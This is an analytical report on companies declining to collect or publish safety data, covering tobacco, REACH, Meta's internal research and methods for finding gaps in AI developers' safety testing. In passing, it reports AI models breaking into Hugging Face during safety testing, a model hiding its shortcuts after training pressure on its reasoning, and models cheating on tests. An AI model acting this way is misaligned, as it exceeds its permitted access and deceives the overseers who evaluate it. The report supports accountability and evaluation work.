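REACH, a European Union chemicals regulation that took effect in 2007, shifted the burden of proof from regulators to companies. A company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a substance a year must register it, with safety data, before selling it. Larger quantities require more data. European officials summed up the rule as "no data, no market". Regulators no longer had to show that a chemical might be dangerous before requiring safety data on it.

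By the last deadline for existing chemicals, in 2018, companies had registered more than 21,000 substances. That is far more than the EPA ever obtained by ordering tests, but a registration need not contain new test results. A company can submit data on a similar chemical or explain why a test is unnecessary, and it must get approval before starting the longest animal studies. When researchers for the German environment ministry (BMUV) screened 1,932 registrations of chemicals sold in the largest quantities, they often found substitute data or reasons for omitting data instead of test results. BMUV's *REACH Compliance* concludes that the data needed improvement.

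Some of these omissions were probably legitimate, because REACH allows testing on vertebrates only as a last resort. Even a weak justification gives regulators something to check, which they didn't have when companies gave no reason for missing data. The United States moved partway toward this approach in 2016, when Congress let the EPA order some tests without first making a finding of risk.

Wagner (2022), in *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm*, proposes that courts make companies investigate widespread harms that they have deliberately avoided studying. The proposal builds on Alexandra Lahav's idea of a "knowledge remedy", in which a defendant must produce research, either instead of paying money or in addition to it.

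### Signs of deliberate non-collection

Four signs help distinguish a deliberate gap from an ordinary one. The tobacco files contain all four, while the industry-wide counts of chemicals contain at most two.

| Sign | Excuse that it weakens | Tobacco | Chemicals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A feasible study | Nobody could have found out | The biological research that Philip Morris moved to Cologne | The screening tests that the National Research Council listed |
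| An internal request for it | Nobody thought of it | Wakeham's 1968 memo | Not visible in the counts |
| A recorded reason for refusing | There was no money or time | Cullman's note about risk "in this country" | Not visible; Wagner infers it from the incentives |
| Public use of the gap | The gap was no use to the company | A 1965 press release saying that research had not established whether smoking caused disease | Telling regulators that the company knew of no harm |

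The recorded reason for refusing a study matters most, and it is also the easiest evidence to keep out of the files, because a manager can refuse in conversation. A request for a study proves little on its own, because research departments propose more studies than anyone can fund, and some of the rejected ones are bound to concern safety. Cullman's note was so damaging because the reason in it had nothing to do with the cost or quality of the science.

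These signs also come from companies that lost in court. The European Environment Agency notes that most corporate sectors have never had their files opened as the tobacco industry has. An honest company's archive might also hold many refused requests and letters from worried lawyers. Until researchers can compare such archives with those of the companies that lost, nobody knows how often the signs would wrongly implicate an honest company.

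AI developers differ from both industries in ways that affect the signs that a company chose not to collect safety data. Smoking causes many diseases, but a researcher in 1968 knew which ones to look for first, and chemical companies had a standard list of tests. A chatbot might give bad medical advice, encourage a delusion or help with a fraud, and its effects depend on what the user says. This makes it easier for a developer to overlook a harm innocently, and harder for a critic to say which study the developer should have run. A cigarette brand or a solvent can also stay much the same for decades, while a developer may replace a model before anyone finishes a long study of it.

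AI developers also publish far more about their own risks than these firms did. No cigarette maker in 1965 issued anything like a system card or an estimate of how many customers its product might be hurting. OpenAI came close to publishing such an estimate when it counted users who showed signs of suicidal planning. This record makes it less plausible that AI developers have a general policy of ignorance. It is weaker evidence about whether any particular gap in their data is deliberate, since the tobacco companies also paid for a great deal of research.

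## What Meta's internal records show

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, also develops AI models and chatbots. Its earlier decisions about research on social media and virtual reality are unusually well documented because former employees have testified under oath and lawsuits have made internal emails public.

### The email of September 2021

In September 2021 The Wall Street Journal published stories based on documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, had taken from the company. In one internal study, 32% of teenage girls reported that Instagram made things worse at times when they were already unhappy with their bodies. Survey answers like these can't prove how Instagram affected the girls, only what they believed, but outsiders had seen nothing like this study from the company. Instagram's head of public policy said the company stood by the research, according to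 the journalism magazine CJR.

The day after the story about teenage girls, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, emailed senior colleagues to ask whether to "change our approach to research and analytics around social issues". Digitpatrox's *Zuckerberg considered changing how Meta studies social issues*, a copy of a report by The Verge, quotes the email at length. The email's subject line included "privileged and confidential", but New Mexico's attorney general obtained it in discovery, and it became public in early 2026.

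Zuckerberg compared Meta with companies that studied these problems less. He wrote that Apple didn't seem to study them or have anyone reviewing content, and that "This has worked surprisingly well for them." He wrote that YouTube "seems to intentionally bury its head in the sand", and that Twitter and Snap perhaps couldn't afford the research. Meta reported more child sexual abuse material than its rivals did, which made its platforms appear to have more of it. Zuckerberg thought leaks might be part of the reason the rest of the industry had "chosen a different approach towards these issues".

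Zuckerberg's email is good evidence that the head of Meta saw a reputational advantage in not studying a platform's problems. He thought this was unfair and wrote that Meta deserved praise for studying its own. He was guessing at his rivals' motives, however, and both YouTube and Snap have published work on safety, so the email is poor evidence about them.

Javier Olivan, then a vice-president, replied that continuing the research was "the responsible thing to do", but suggested limiting it to problems that clearly correlated with use of Meta's products. But finding out whether a problem correlates with use requires research. A few days later another executive, Guy Rosen, set out options. The mildest was to centralise the teams working on sensitive topics, which would give Meta more control over who saw their work, and the most drastic was to disband them and hire outsiders when needed. The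 executives recommended centralising. Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram, was about to testify to Congress and objected to announcing the change afterwards, because "it will make it look like I was hiding something". Meta announced it before he testified.

*Meta questioned continuing research in light of leaks, US documents show* (Hughes and Swift, 2026) describes Zuckerberg as asking whether Meta should stop researching mental health harms. The wording that The Verge quoted is milder, and the executives didn't choose to disband the teams. The emails do show that Meta considered doing less research because of bad publicity and decided to tighten access to the results.

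### Project Mercury

Before the leak, Meta had tried a better method than asking girls how Instagram affected them. Firstpost dates the start of this study, Project Mercury, to late 2019. Jacobs's *Meta shut down an internal study* describes how Meta worked with Nielsen, a survey company, and asked selected users to deactivate their Facebook accounts for a week. Those who stopped using Facebook reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison (measuring oneself against other people). Meta then called off further work.

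These details come from a court filing by lawyers for American school districts that are suing Meta and other platforms. A Reuters report on the filing, carried by Carrier Management, noted that the underlying documents were not public and that Meta had asked the court to strike them. According to the filing, Meta internally blamed the result on the "existing media narrative" about the company. One Meta researcher insisted that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. Another employee worried that keeping quiet would resemble the tobacco companies' behaviour.

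Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the company stopped because the study's methodology was flawed. The flaw was that the pilot failed to overcome expectation effects. People who have heard that Facebook is bad for them expect to feel better after leaving it, and may report feeling better for that reason alone.

This criticism is sound. Patients in a drug trial needn't know whether they are taking the drug or a placebo, but everyone knows whether they have left Facebook. Suppose that people who left scored five points lower on a depression scale. If three of those points came from expecting to feel better, Facebook's real effect was two points, and if all five did, Facebook had no effect. A pilot that measured only how people felt couldn't distinguish these cases, so it didn't prove that Facebook caused the harm.

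The criticism is a much weaker reason to stop. Participants inevitably know that they have deactivated their accounts, so Meta could have foreseen the problem before the pilot began. In a second study, Meta could have asked participants beforehand what they expected and checked whether those who expected no benefit also improved. It could also have included a group who gave up a different app with an equally bad reputation.

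Meta could even have changed what Facebook showed to some volunteers without telling them who was in which group, a test that outsiders can't run. It had reason to be wary, because in 2012 Facebook secretly altered how positive or negative the posts were in almost 700,000 users' feeds, and the published results caused an outcry two years later. But people were largely angry about the lack of consent, and volunteers could have given theirs.

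Academics often treat a pilot as preparation for a larger study. *Testing the causal impact of social media usage around the globe* (Rathje, Ašimović and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan for a global experiment, following pilots with 894 people in three countries. Meta employees also worked with academics on a much larger experiment around the 2020 American election, which found that deactivating Facebook slightly improved people's mood.

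If the filing is accurate, Mercury involved both suppression and non-collection, since Meta kept the pilot's result to itself and didn't run the study that might have settled what the result meant. The filing also says that Meta told Congress it had no ability to quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls. One week of data from a Facebook pilot wouldn't have provided that figure, so the statement may have been literally true, but Meta had stopped research that might have made an answer possible.

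### What the virtual reality researchers were told

In September 2025 two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified under oath to a Senate subcommittee. Both had studied the safety of people using Meta's virtual reality headsets. The transcript, Senate Judiciary Committee's *Hidden Harms* (2026), contains allegations about every stage of research:

| Stage | What the witness described | Type |
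|---|---|---|
| Choosing a study | Meta wouldn't let Savage measure what share of children suffered harm in virtual reality | Non-collection |
| Funding a study | Meta cancelled Project Horton, on users' real ages, after its chief technology officer had approved it with more than $1 million | Non-collection |
| Repeating a survey | Lawyers told Sattizahn that a survey showing psychological harm to women couldn't run again with the same questions | Non-collection |
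| Interviewing users | Meta had Sattizahn's team delete notes and recordings from a family in Germany | Suppression |
| Writing a report | Lawyers told Sattizahn to take out slides and lines | Suppression |

In the German interview, a boy said that someone in virtual reality had sexually propositioned his younger brother, who was eight or nine, and asked for nude photographs. Sattizahn said Meta tried to stop the questions during the interview, although the boy's mother wanted to hear more. Sattizahn had understood that the research was meant to produce a record showing that the headsets were safe to sell in Germany.

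Removing a slide could destroy a finding permanently, because researchers had to delete the raw data within 90 days. Sattizahn also testified that lawyers required that outside contractors collect data, so that the company could have anything "too sensitive" erased. He said the lawyers told him dozens of times that such data were too risky to have, because an outside audit would reveal that Meta knew about the harms. Cullman gave a similar reason for doing tobacco research abroad, but he put it in writing, whereas the evidence here is Sattizahn's recollection of conversations.

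Some written evidence exists about children's ages. At the hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal read from messages that The Washington Post had reported. In one, a Meta lawyer advised wording a question "to ensure that participants do not volunteer information about users under 13". A lawyer also advised that a researcher couldn't destroy answers already collected but could collect fewer such answers, or none, in future. That advice fits the American rules on destroying evidence.

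The American children's privacy law gives companies another reason not to learn users' ages. It requires a parent's consent before a company collects personal data from a child under 13, and it covers a general-audience service when the company actually knows that a user is that young. Zuckerberg told the Senate in January 2024 that Meta removed users under 13 "if we find them". Savage believed that leaders cancelled Project Horton because it would have found too many of them. Meta gave her no explanation, so this is her inference, as is her belief that only Zuckerberg could have overruled the chief technology officer.

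The same law provides a possible defence. A lawyer might tell researchers not to gather information about young children, or have a recording deleted, because collecting it without a parent's consent would be illegal. This could explain the advice about survey questions, but not the dropping of questions about harm to women. It is also a poor explanation for the German case if, as Sattizahn said, the mother had consented. Meta could also have counted reports involving children without keeping anyone's name.

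Meta called the researchers' claims a few examples "stitched together to fit a predetermined and false narrative" and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including young people's safety. If so, Meta had no general ban on safety research. Sattizahn's survey in January 2023 found that nearly half of Meta's virtual reality users had experienced harm, and one in ten had experienced severe harm.

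As with published test results, the count of studies means little unless we also know how many Meta refused or its lawyers altered. Five refusals might reflect ordinary budgeting, unless they were the only proposals that would have measured how often adults approached children.

The witnesses sometimes claimed more than they could know. Savage said that most of the people she met in virtual reality sounded younger than 13. When Senator Josh Hawley restated this as most *users* being under 13, she agreed. The people one researcher meets in virtual rooms are not a random sample of users, and Project Horton might have produced a better estimate.

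Sattizahn is also a former employee whom Meta fired, but his account has some support from other sources. He said that after Haugen's disclosures Meta closed off internal groups and made it hard for teams to share data, which is consistent with the 2021 emails. Four other current and former employees contributed to the disclosure to Congress. Two of them, Joshua DeFriez and William Sevedge, gave up their anonymity in July 2026. Their lawyers' letter, which Grassley (2026) attached to a letter to Meta, says that the company told them to avoid research that could expose it to liability under the children's privacy law. It also alleges that Meta dismissed both for helping the Senate. DeFriez's managers told him that a reorganisation had eliminated his job. No court has ruled on these claims.

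### The verdicts and the settlement

In its case against Meta, New Mexico argued that disclosing the harms the company had identified internally would have corrected its public claims that its platforms were safe. MediaPost's *Meta Found Liable For Violating New Mexico Consumer Protection Law* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misrepresenting the safety of Facebook and Instagram. According to Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026), jurors determined that Meta had knowingly harmed children's mental health and concealed what it knew about child sexual exploitation.

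Sattizahn testified at that trial, and Meta's lawyers cross-examined him. The jury also watched a recorded deposition in which Zuckerberg discussed Instagram filters that seemed to promote plastic surgery. He said he hadn't found the anecdotal examples convincing as "clear evidence" of harm (Fortune, 2026). Anecdotes are weak evidence, but Meta was in a much better position than its critics to collect something stronger, which raises the question of whether it tried.

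In August the New Mexico judge found that Meta had created a public nuisance, ordered it to pay another $567 million and required changes to its platforms. Meta said it would appeal.

The Los Angeles case concerned one woman, aged 20 at the trial, who said she had become addicted to social media as a child. A day after the New Mexico verdict, a jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming her. It awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. According to *Court Denies Motion to Overturn $6 Million Verdict*, a statement from her lawyers at Lanier Law Firm, the jurors found malice, oppression and fraud, including concealment. Internal research is most relevant to such findings, but a verdict doesn't show which exhibits persuaded the jury.

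On 9 June, the judge refused a new trial (Insurance Journal, 2026). Both companies filed notices of appeal in July (Huamani, 2026, *YouTube appeals verdict, argues it isn’t a social media platform*). Glenn Cohen, a law professor interviewed in Harvard Gazette's *Social media firms lost two bellwether cases, but future remains unclear*, expected them to rely on Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for what users post. A win on that ground would overturn the verdict even if everything the jury heard about internal research was accurate.

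A third jury, in Oakland, was hearing claims by four states when Meta settled on 26 August. *Meta reaches $16.68 billion settlement over social media harms to children* (Reuters, 2026) gives the maximum payment and reports that Meta denied wrongdoing. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026) reports that Meta put the total at $18 billion, which apparently includes a large award to Texas. Meta will pay over ten years, and about $5.3 billion depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar protections and paying the same amount between them. An independent auditor will assess how well Meta's new safety features work, which should produce some evidence that Meta doesn't control. A judge approved the agreement the same day (Mealey's, *Judge Approves $17B Settlement In Meta Social Media Addiction MDL*, 2026).

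Thousands of suits by individuals and school districts continue, according to EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Social Media Giants to Pay $27 Million in School Suit Accord* reports that the first school district case due for trial ended in a $27 million settlement with all the companies. As a result, no jury in that case weighed the evidence on Mercury. Associated Press' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026) reports that in October a judge ordered Meta to pay the state $25 billion in a separate case about privacy and content moderation.

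### Two opposite lessons

The emails prove that Meta's leaders weighed the drawbacks of knowing about harm, and Meta says it stopped Mercury. Two juries have also found against the company, subject to appeal. The evidence for the instructions to the virtual reality researchers consists of sworn testimony and a few messages, and Meta disputes what they show. Nobody has proved that Meta stopped Mercury because it disliked the result.

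Project Horton comes closest to the deliberate non-collection seen in the tobacco files. The study seems to have been feasible, a researcher had asked for it, and Meta could truthfully tell the Senate that it removed the young children it found from its platforms. But the available evidence doesn't include a record of why someone cancelled the study.

None of this shows how Meta decides what to test in its AI models, and Sattizahn never worked on its chatbots. When Senator Adam Schiff asked whether other technology companies treated research the same way, Sattizahn said that "this is pure Meta" and that he hadn't heard of lawyers having such control elsewhere. His answer is consistent with Zuckerberg's view that rivals did less research, because a company with few safety researchers has little need for lawyers to restrain them.

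An executive at an AI company could conclude from the New Mexico verdict that hiding research is expensive. The jury punished Meta for misleading the public about safety, and Meta's internal findings helped show that it knew its public statements were misleading.

The same executive could conclude that the mistake was doing the research. Ortutay and Chan trace the states' investigation to the newspaper reports of 2021, which relied on Meta's own studies. The allegations in the school districts' filing are mostly less detailed against the other platforms than against Meta. Soon after Haugen's leak, Platformer's *Why these Facebook research scandals are different* observed that doing less research would be a natural reaction for anyone running the company.

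YouTube's experience counts against that conclusion. If Zuckerberg was right that YouTube had buried its head in the sand, that didn't protect it from the Los Angeles verdict. But YouTube wasn't a defendant in New Mexico or in the states' trial, and it hadn't agreed to match Meta's payment when Meta settled. Differences between the products may explain this just as well as differences in research.

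The penalties are also small for Meta. The $942 million from the two phases of the New Mexico case is less than six days of its 2025 profit of about $60 billion, and its shares rose on the morning of the August settlement. As in the liability example, the cost of fixing the harm may matter more, since a fix could mean losing users who spend hours a day on the product. Meta could have published Mercury's result in 2020, explained the problem of expectations and paid for a better study. It didn't, so the case can't show whether publishing would have cost Meta more or less than staying silent.

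## Finding safety tests that were not run or not published

Most of what outsiders know about Meta's abandoned studies came from leaks, testimony and legal discovery. To find out what an AI developer has not tested, outsiders usually have only its published documents, but a careful reader can learn a lot from what those documents leave out.

### Making a grid

The method is to list the harms that matter, find out which tests exist for each, and mark what every developer reports. The reader then compares the developers with one another and with their own earlier system cards, and asks them about the blanks. Here is a small invented example:

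| Harm | A possible test | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with making a chemical weapon | Ask experts' questions about each stage of the work | Result published | Result published |
| Political persuasion | Measure people's views before and after a conversation | Result in 2024, nothing found in 2026 | Nothing found |
| Unsafe medical advice | Have doctors grade a sample of answers | "We test for this", no result | Result published |
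| Depression among heavy users | Follow volunteers for several months | Nothing found | Nothing found |

Developer B's result on medical advice shows that such a test is feasible, and A's 2024 result shows that A knew how to measure persuasion. The last row is the hardest to interpret because both developers may have avoided the study, or it may simply be slow and expensive.

If a developer has listed a harm as a risk, it can't easily say that nobody thought of it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose about their main AI models. Nine published the risks they had considered during development, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results when the model came out. A developer's list may leave out harms that doctors or parents worry about, so the grid should draw on outside lists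 too.

The entries also need more detail than a tick or a cross. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) wrote "None found" when they could find no public information and "None" only when they had confirmed that something didn't exist. Leaving a box in the grid empty in both cases means treating a failed search as proof that the developer skipped the test.

### How often a search misses something

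Searches often miss public information. Six of the 13 companies in the transparency index did not submit a report, so Wan and colleagues searched public documents for the relevant details and had an AI agent search the same sources. The researchers were experienced and knew exactly what they were looking for, but the agent found information they had missed on an average of 13 of the 100 items per company. They found information that the agent had missed on eight items.

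Wan and colleagues then sent draft scores to all 13 companies. After the replies, the average score rose by almost ten points out of 100. Some companies may have disclosed information for the first time in those replies, so the rise may not be entirely due to search errors. Still, anyone who publishes such a grid before developers have reviewed it will probably report some gaps that don't exist.

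### What the surveys found

Twelve of the 13 companies in the transparency index published tests of what their models can do, but only four published risk tests at release. The twelve evidently have people who know how to test models. Only three companies published evidence of how well their safeguards work, and only IBM published enough for an outsider to repeat its risk tests. Wan and colleagues suggest that results on ability help sell a model, while results on risk could lead to lawsuits.

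The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025, but the two years are hard to compare because only nine of the 100 items stayed the same and the researchers deliberately made some of the others stricter. Comparing a single item over time is safer, and it does show some loss of information. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

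The agent index covers 30 products that use software tools to carry out tasks with little supervision. It has eight entries on safety for each product, and 135 of the 240 were blank. For 25 of the products, the researchers found no results from the company's own safety tests, and for 23 they found nothing about outside testing. Anthropic's Claude Code was the only product with information in all eight entries, while the products of Moonshot AI and Manus each had information in one.

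Agents are easy to overlook because many companies build them on another company's model. The model may have a long system card, but the agent can do things that the model alone can't, such as filling in forms or sending emails. Only four of the 30 agents had their own system cards. Comet, a web browser from Perplexity, can work through a task with little chance for the user to step in. Staufer and colleagues found no safety tests of Comet as an agent, although Perplexity had published research on defending against malicious instructions in web pages. Outside security researchers had found several vulnerabilities to such instructions in Comet during 2025.

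*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 later sources, mostly by outsiders. It scored each source on seven topics, including bias, privacy and environmental impact. A source scored 0 on a topic if it reported no evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result and 3 for a result with enough detail to interpret it. Developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64.

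Part of that gap comes from the study's design. A developer's report could score zero on any topic it left out, but few outside studies would score zero, because the researchers found them by searching for those topics. The scores measure how fully a source describes a test, so a poor test can still score 3 if it is fully described.

The changes over time are more useful. Scores for reporting on environmental impact averaged 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 and 0.18 for those released three years later. The averages alone could mislead because the developers differ from quarter to quarter, but Reuel and colleagues also compared successive models from the same company. Meta reported bias tests in detail for its language models up to Llama 2, but mentioned them only vaguely for its most recent release. The decline isn't uniform, however. The average score for bias rose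 from 0.32 to 1.09 between the second and third quarters of 2025.

Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people who worked for developers. One said that the environment had become a touchy subject and that companies reported nothing so that they wouldn't look bad. Another said that bias wasn't a priority in the current political climate and that evaluations often ran only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". This last remark is the most relevant to non-collection because it is about running tests, not just publishing them. Ten anonymous interviews can't show how common the attitude is, and other interviewees gave more ordinary reasons, such as a lack of staff and of good methods.

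### Counting research papers

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* examines research papers rather than system cards. It covers 9,439 papers on generative AI that five companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. Of these, 1,178 concerned safety or reliability. Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with high-risk areas of actual use, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. Six company papers dealt with behavioural risks such as flattery and persuasion, and none of the six covered addiction or users forming relationships with chatbots.

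Most of the companies' safety research was about training models to behave well and testing them before release. Even among papers on testing, from both companies and universities, only about 15 to 35% dealt in any depth with models in use. That range is rough because two AI models sorted the papers and left many unclassified.

The 4% is a share of all the companies' papers on generative AI, most of which are not about safety. The figure for universities, which have no chatbot sales to protect, was only 6%. Commercial caution therefore can't fully explain the low shares, and university researchers may have avoided these topics because they couldn't get the data. The companies also devoted a slightly larger share of their papers to safety than the universities did, 16% compared with 12%.

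A count of published papers doesn't reliably show which tests a company ran. The researchers identified papers on high-risk topics by searching titles and abstracts for particular words, so they could have missed a paper on "emotional reliance" that never used the word "addictive". They also left out system cards and didn't collect papers from Meta's website. The figures are good evidence that public knowledge about AI in use is limited, but they can't distinguish research that nobody did from research that a company did and never published.

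A more recent survey found some improvement. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) examined 13 developers and found that the public knows more than ever about how people use AI and how it might affect jobs. But outsiders still don't know how common serious incidents and most kinds of harm are. Developers do report the child sexual abuse material they find, so they can evidently count at least one kind of misuse.

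### Persuasion tests at OpenAI

Following one harm through one company's documents gives a clearer picture than a survey score. In December 2023 OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, a plan for detecting dangerous abilities before they cause a disaster. It promised to keep improving its tests for four categories of risk, including persuasion, and to indicate the level of each before and after adding safeguards. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi quotes the definition of the highest level of persuasion risk, a model that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests.

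In August 2024, OpenAI measured how articles and chats by GPT-4o changed people's political opinions, and compared them with articles by professional writers. GPT-4o did better than the writers in three of twelve cases. OpenAI rated persuasion a medium risk, the only category above low. By the time of GPT-4.5, in February 2025, the published tests were contests between AI models, in which one model tried to get another to hand over money or say a secret word. The rating was medium again, but the two sets of results aren't comparable, because a model that can trick another model may be no good at changing a voter's mind.

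On 15 April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. It covers only harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company said that the risks of persuasion didn't fit and that many of them needed a response from society. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that OpenAI would instead rely on rules for its models, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The system card for its next major models, o3 and o4-mini, came out a day later and reports assessments in the three remaining categories.

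OpenAI's reason is sensible for modest persuasion, since a chatbot that shifts a few votes does not kill thousands of people. It is less convincing for the highest level of persuasion in the first version of the framework, because a model that could talk almost anyone into almost anything might well cause a disaster. thezvi rejected the explanation and argued that a need for action by society did not relieve OpenAI of responsibility. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe was more neutral, telling Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a matter for society and regulators or for its usage rules. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments" but was glad overall that it had updated the framework.

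In the same revision, OpenAI demoted nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of topics for further research, but for a different reason. It said that nobody could fully study nuclear weapons outside a classified setting. OpenAI could hardly have said the same about persuasion, because it had already published persuasion results for more than one model. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its own framework in September 2025, so the state of the science didn't force OpenAI's decision about persuasion. Manipulation is still difficult to measure, though. For example, how often a model tries to manipulate people doesn't reliably predict how often it succeeds.

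OpenAI announced and explained the change, so this isn't concealment. It dropped its commitment to measure persuasion before each major release but said it would keep studying how persuasive its models are. Someone extending the comparison to the September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra would have to search the whole document, because a persuasion test could appear under misuse or alignment.

### Gaps behind a published result

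Even where a developer has published a result, a second test may be missing. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, so a test of the finished model shows how well the safeguards work. A test without the safeguards shows what the model could do for someone who got around them. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, found that most companies reported only one of the two. For older models, OpenAI reported both tests for o1, Anthropic reported only tests without safeguards for Claude 3 and 3.5, and Google reported only tests with safeguards for Gemini 1.5.

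An experiment by Bowen and colleagues shows why it is necessary to test both a model's dangerous knowledge and its compliance with dangerous requests. GPT-4o and o1 each correctly answered 70 to 75% of a set of chemistry questions that measured potentially dangerous knowledge but were mild enough not to trigger a refusal. When the researchers rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a weapon might make, GPT-4o complied with half and o1 with fewer than 15%. The two models would have seemed equally risky to a reader who saw only the first result.

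Refusals can also make an ability look smaller than it is. Suppose a model refuses 50 of 100 questions about weapons, answers 30 correctly and gets 20 wrong. Its score is 30%, but it might have known the answers to all 50 questions it refused. OpenAI's framework calls for testing a version that almost never refuses. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI counted refusals as successes. In this example, that would give the model 80%, the most it could have scored by answering every question. A grid should record how the developer dealt with refusals, because scores that treat them differently may not be comparable.

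A developer can also run the right test but make too little effort to draw out the model's abilities. A model may fail a hacking task when it has one attempt and no tools, but succeed with twenty attempts and good software tools. OpenAI says it treats any single effort to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound on what people might later get from it. If a card reports a low score but doesn't say what tools the model had or how many attempts it made, the reader can't tell whether the model lacks the ability or the test failed to reveal it.

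Dates also matter because a safety report that is missing at release may be published later. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card because it did not consider the model to be at the frontier. A record of missing results can also be out of date. The page by Bowen and colleagues is dated July 2025 and describes the safety results for OpenAI's deep research tool as still to come, but OpenAI's April announcement lists them among those it had already published.

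Cards can also change after publication. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out on 3 September, and six days later OpenAI revised it to explain more of the limits of its alignment tests. OpenAI added a warning that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". This revision made the card more cautious, but a later one could remove a result, so a dated copy is worth saving.

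Models that a company uses only internally may never have a card. OpenAI's framework covers major internal agents, but OpenAI promises to publish results for "major deployments" without specifying whether those include internal ones. Internal models can still do harm. During safety testing in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, argued afterwards that public release was no longer the important point at which harm begins. If he is right, a grid of released products will miss some of the most important tests.

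### When developers publish bad news

Developers also publish results that they could have withheld. In October 2026 Google reported that it had mistakenly penalized a model's written reasoning during training, and that the model then took more shortcuts without mentioning them. Outsiders probably would not have discovered this, and reporting it made Google look careless.

In August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, after testing its unreleased Astra model, the company couldn't rule out that the model had reached "critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level of danger in its framework. OpenAI had reached that conclusion only the night before. The announcement is strong evidence that OpenAI tests for this danger and sometimes reports it early. But a warning that a model may be extremely good at hacking is also evidence to customers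 and investors that it is powerful, so the announcement was less damaging than Google's admission.

These cases are evidence that developers don't hide every unfavourable result. If a developer has reported bad results before, its silence about a test it certainly ran is more reassuring, though not necessarily when the test concerns a different harm. A company may report bad results on hacking, where governments expect a warning, and say nothing about persuasion or bias.

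### Evaluators who run out of time

Some test results are missing because the testers couldn't do the work. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some outside evaluators had only days to study a new model, down from weeks. Several testers often share one connection with a usage cap, so they can't run large tests before the release. Larger tests also need more computing power. Some models cheat on tests, which makes even completed tests harder to interpret.

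Good tests can be expensive to make. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a customer wanted a harder cybersecurity test that used real software weaknesses not yet made public. Each weakness can cost $50,000 to $100,000, so a test with 20 of them could cost up to $2 million to build.

These limits excuse the evaluators more than the developers. A developer decides how early outsiders get a model and how much they can use it. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the testing organisation METR, said that companies give access voluntarily and that evaluators therefore "have to stay on their good side". An outside team that had four days with a model can reasonably skip a test. The developer had the model for much longer and could have run the test itself. But developers also have limited staff and computing power, and a test that takes months may be impossible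 before a release.

### Asking about the blanks

A blank on its own shows only that a reasonable search found no published result. The developer may have skipped the test or kept the result private, or the searcher may have missed a result published in another document or under a different heading.

The quickest way to narrow down whether a safety test was not run or not published is to ask the company a question that is hard to answer vaguely. For example, did it measure a particular model's effect on people's political opinions before release, with or without safeguards, and will it publish the result? Any company will say yes if asked only whether it takes persuasion seriously.

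| Reply | What it establishes |
|---|---|
| "Yes, the result is here" | The search missed it, or the company hadn't published it before |
| "Yes, but we can't share it" | The evidence exists, and the dispute is about access |
| "No" | Non-collection, for a reason still to be found out |
| "We test our models extensively" | Nothing about this test |
| No reply | Very little |

If the company says it did not run the test, the rest of the grid may show that the test was possible. The company can still say that the test had proved uninformative or that another danger had become more urgent, and either could be true.

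Staufer and colleagues gave companies four weeks to correct the entries on their agents, but received substantive comments on only 4 of the 30. Because so many companies don't reply, a company's silence is very weak evidence that it has something to hide.

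## Estimating failures that were never recorded

A developer that answers every question about its tests honestly may still not know how often its models fail, because many failures leave no record. A company that reports three incidents in a year may have had three or three hundred. Outsiders can sometimes estimate the true number, but they first need to know how failures get recorded.

### From failure to record

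Suppose a chatbot tells a user to take a dangerous dose of a drug. A monitor or a person has to notice the answer, and someone has to judge it a failure. The company then has to store a record that staff can find, and report the failure. The table follows two invented developers through these steps.

| Step | How failures get lost | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| It happens | | 1,000 | 100 |
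| Something detects it | The monitor doesn't cover that product or looks for other harms | 100 | 90 |
| Someone classifies it as a failure | Staff take it for a glitch or the user's mistake | 50 | 72 |
| The developer stores it | The log expires, or the only note is in a private message | 40 | 72 |
| The developer reports it | No rule requires a report, or a manager thinks it too minor | 10 | 36 |

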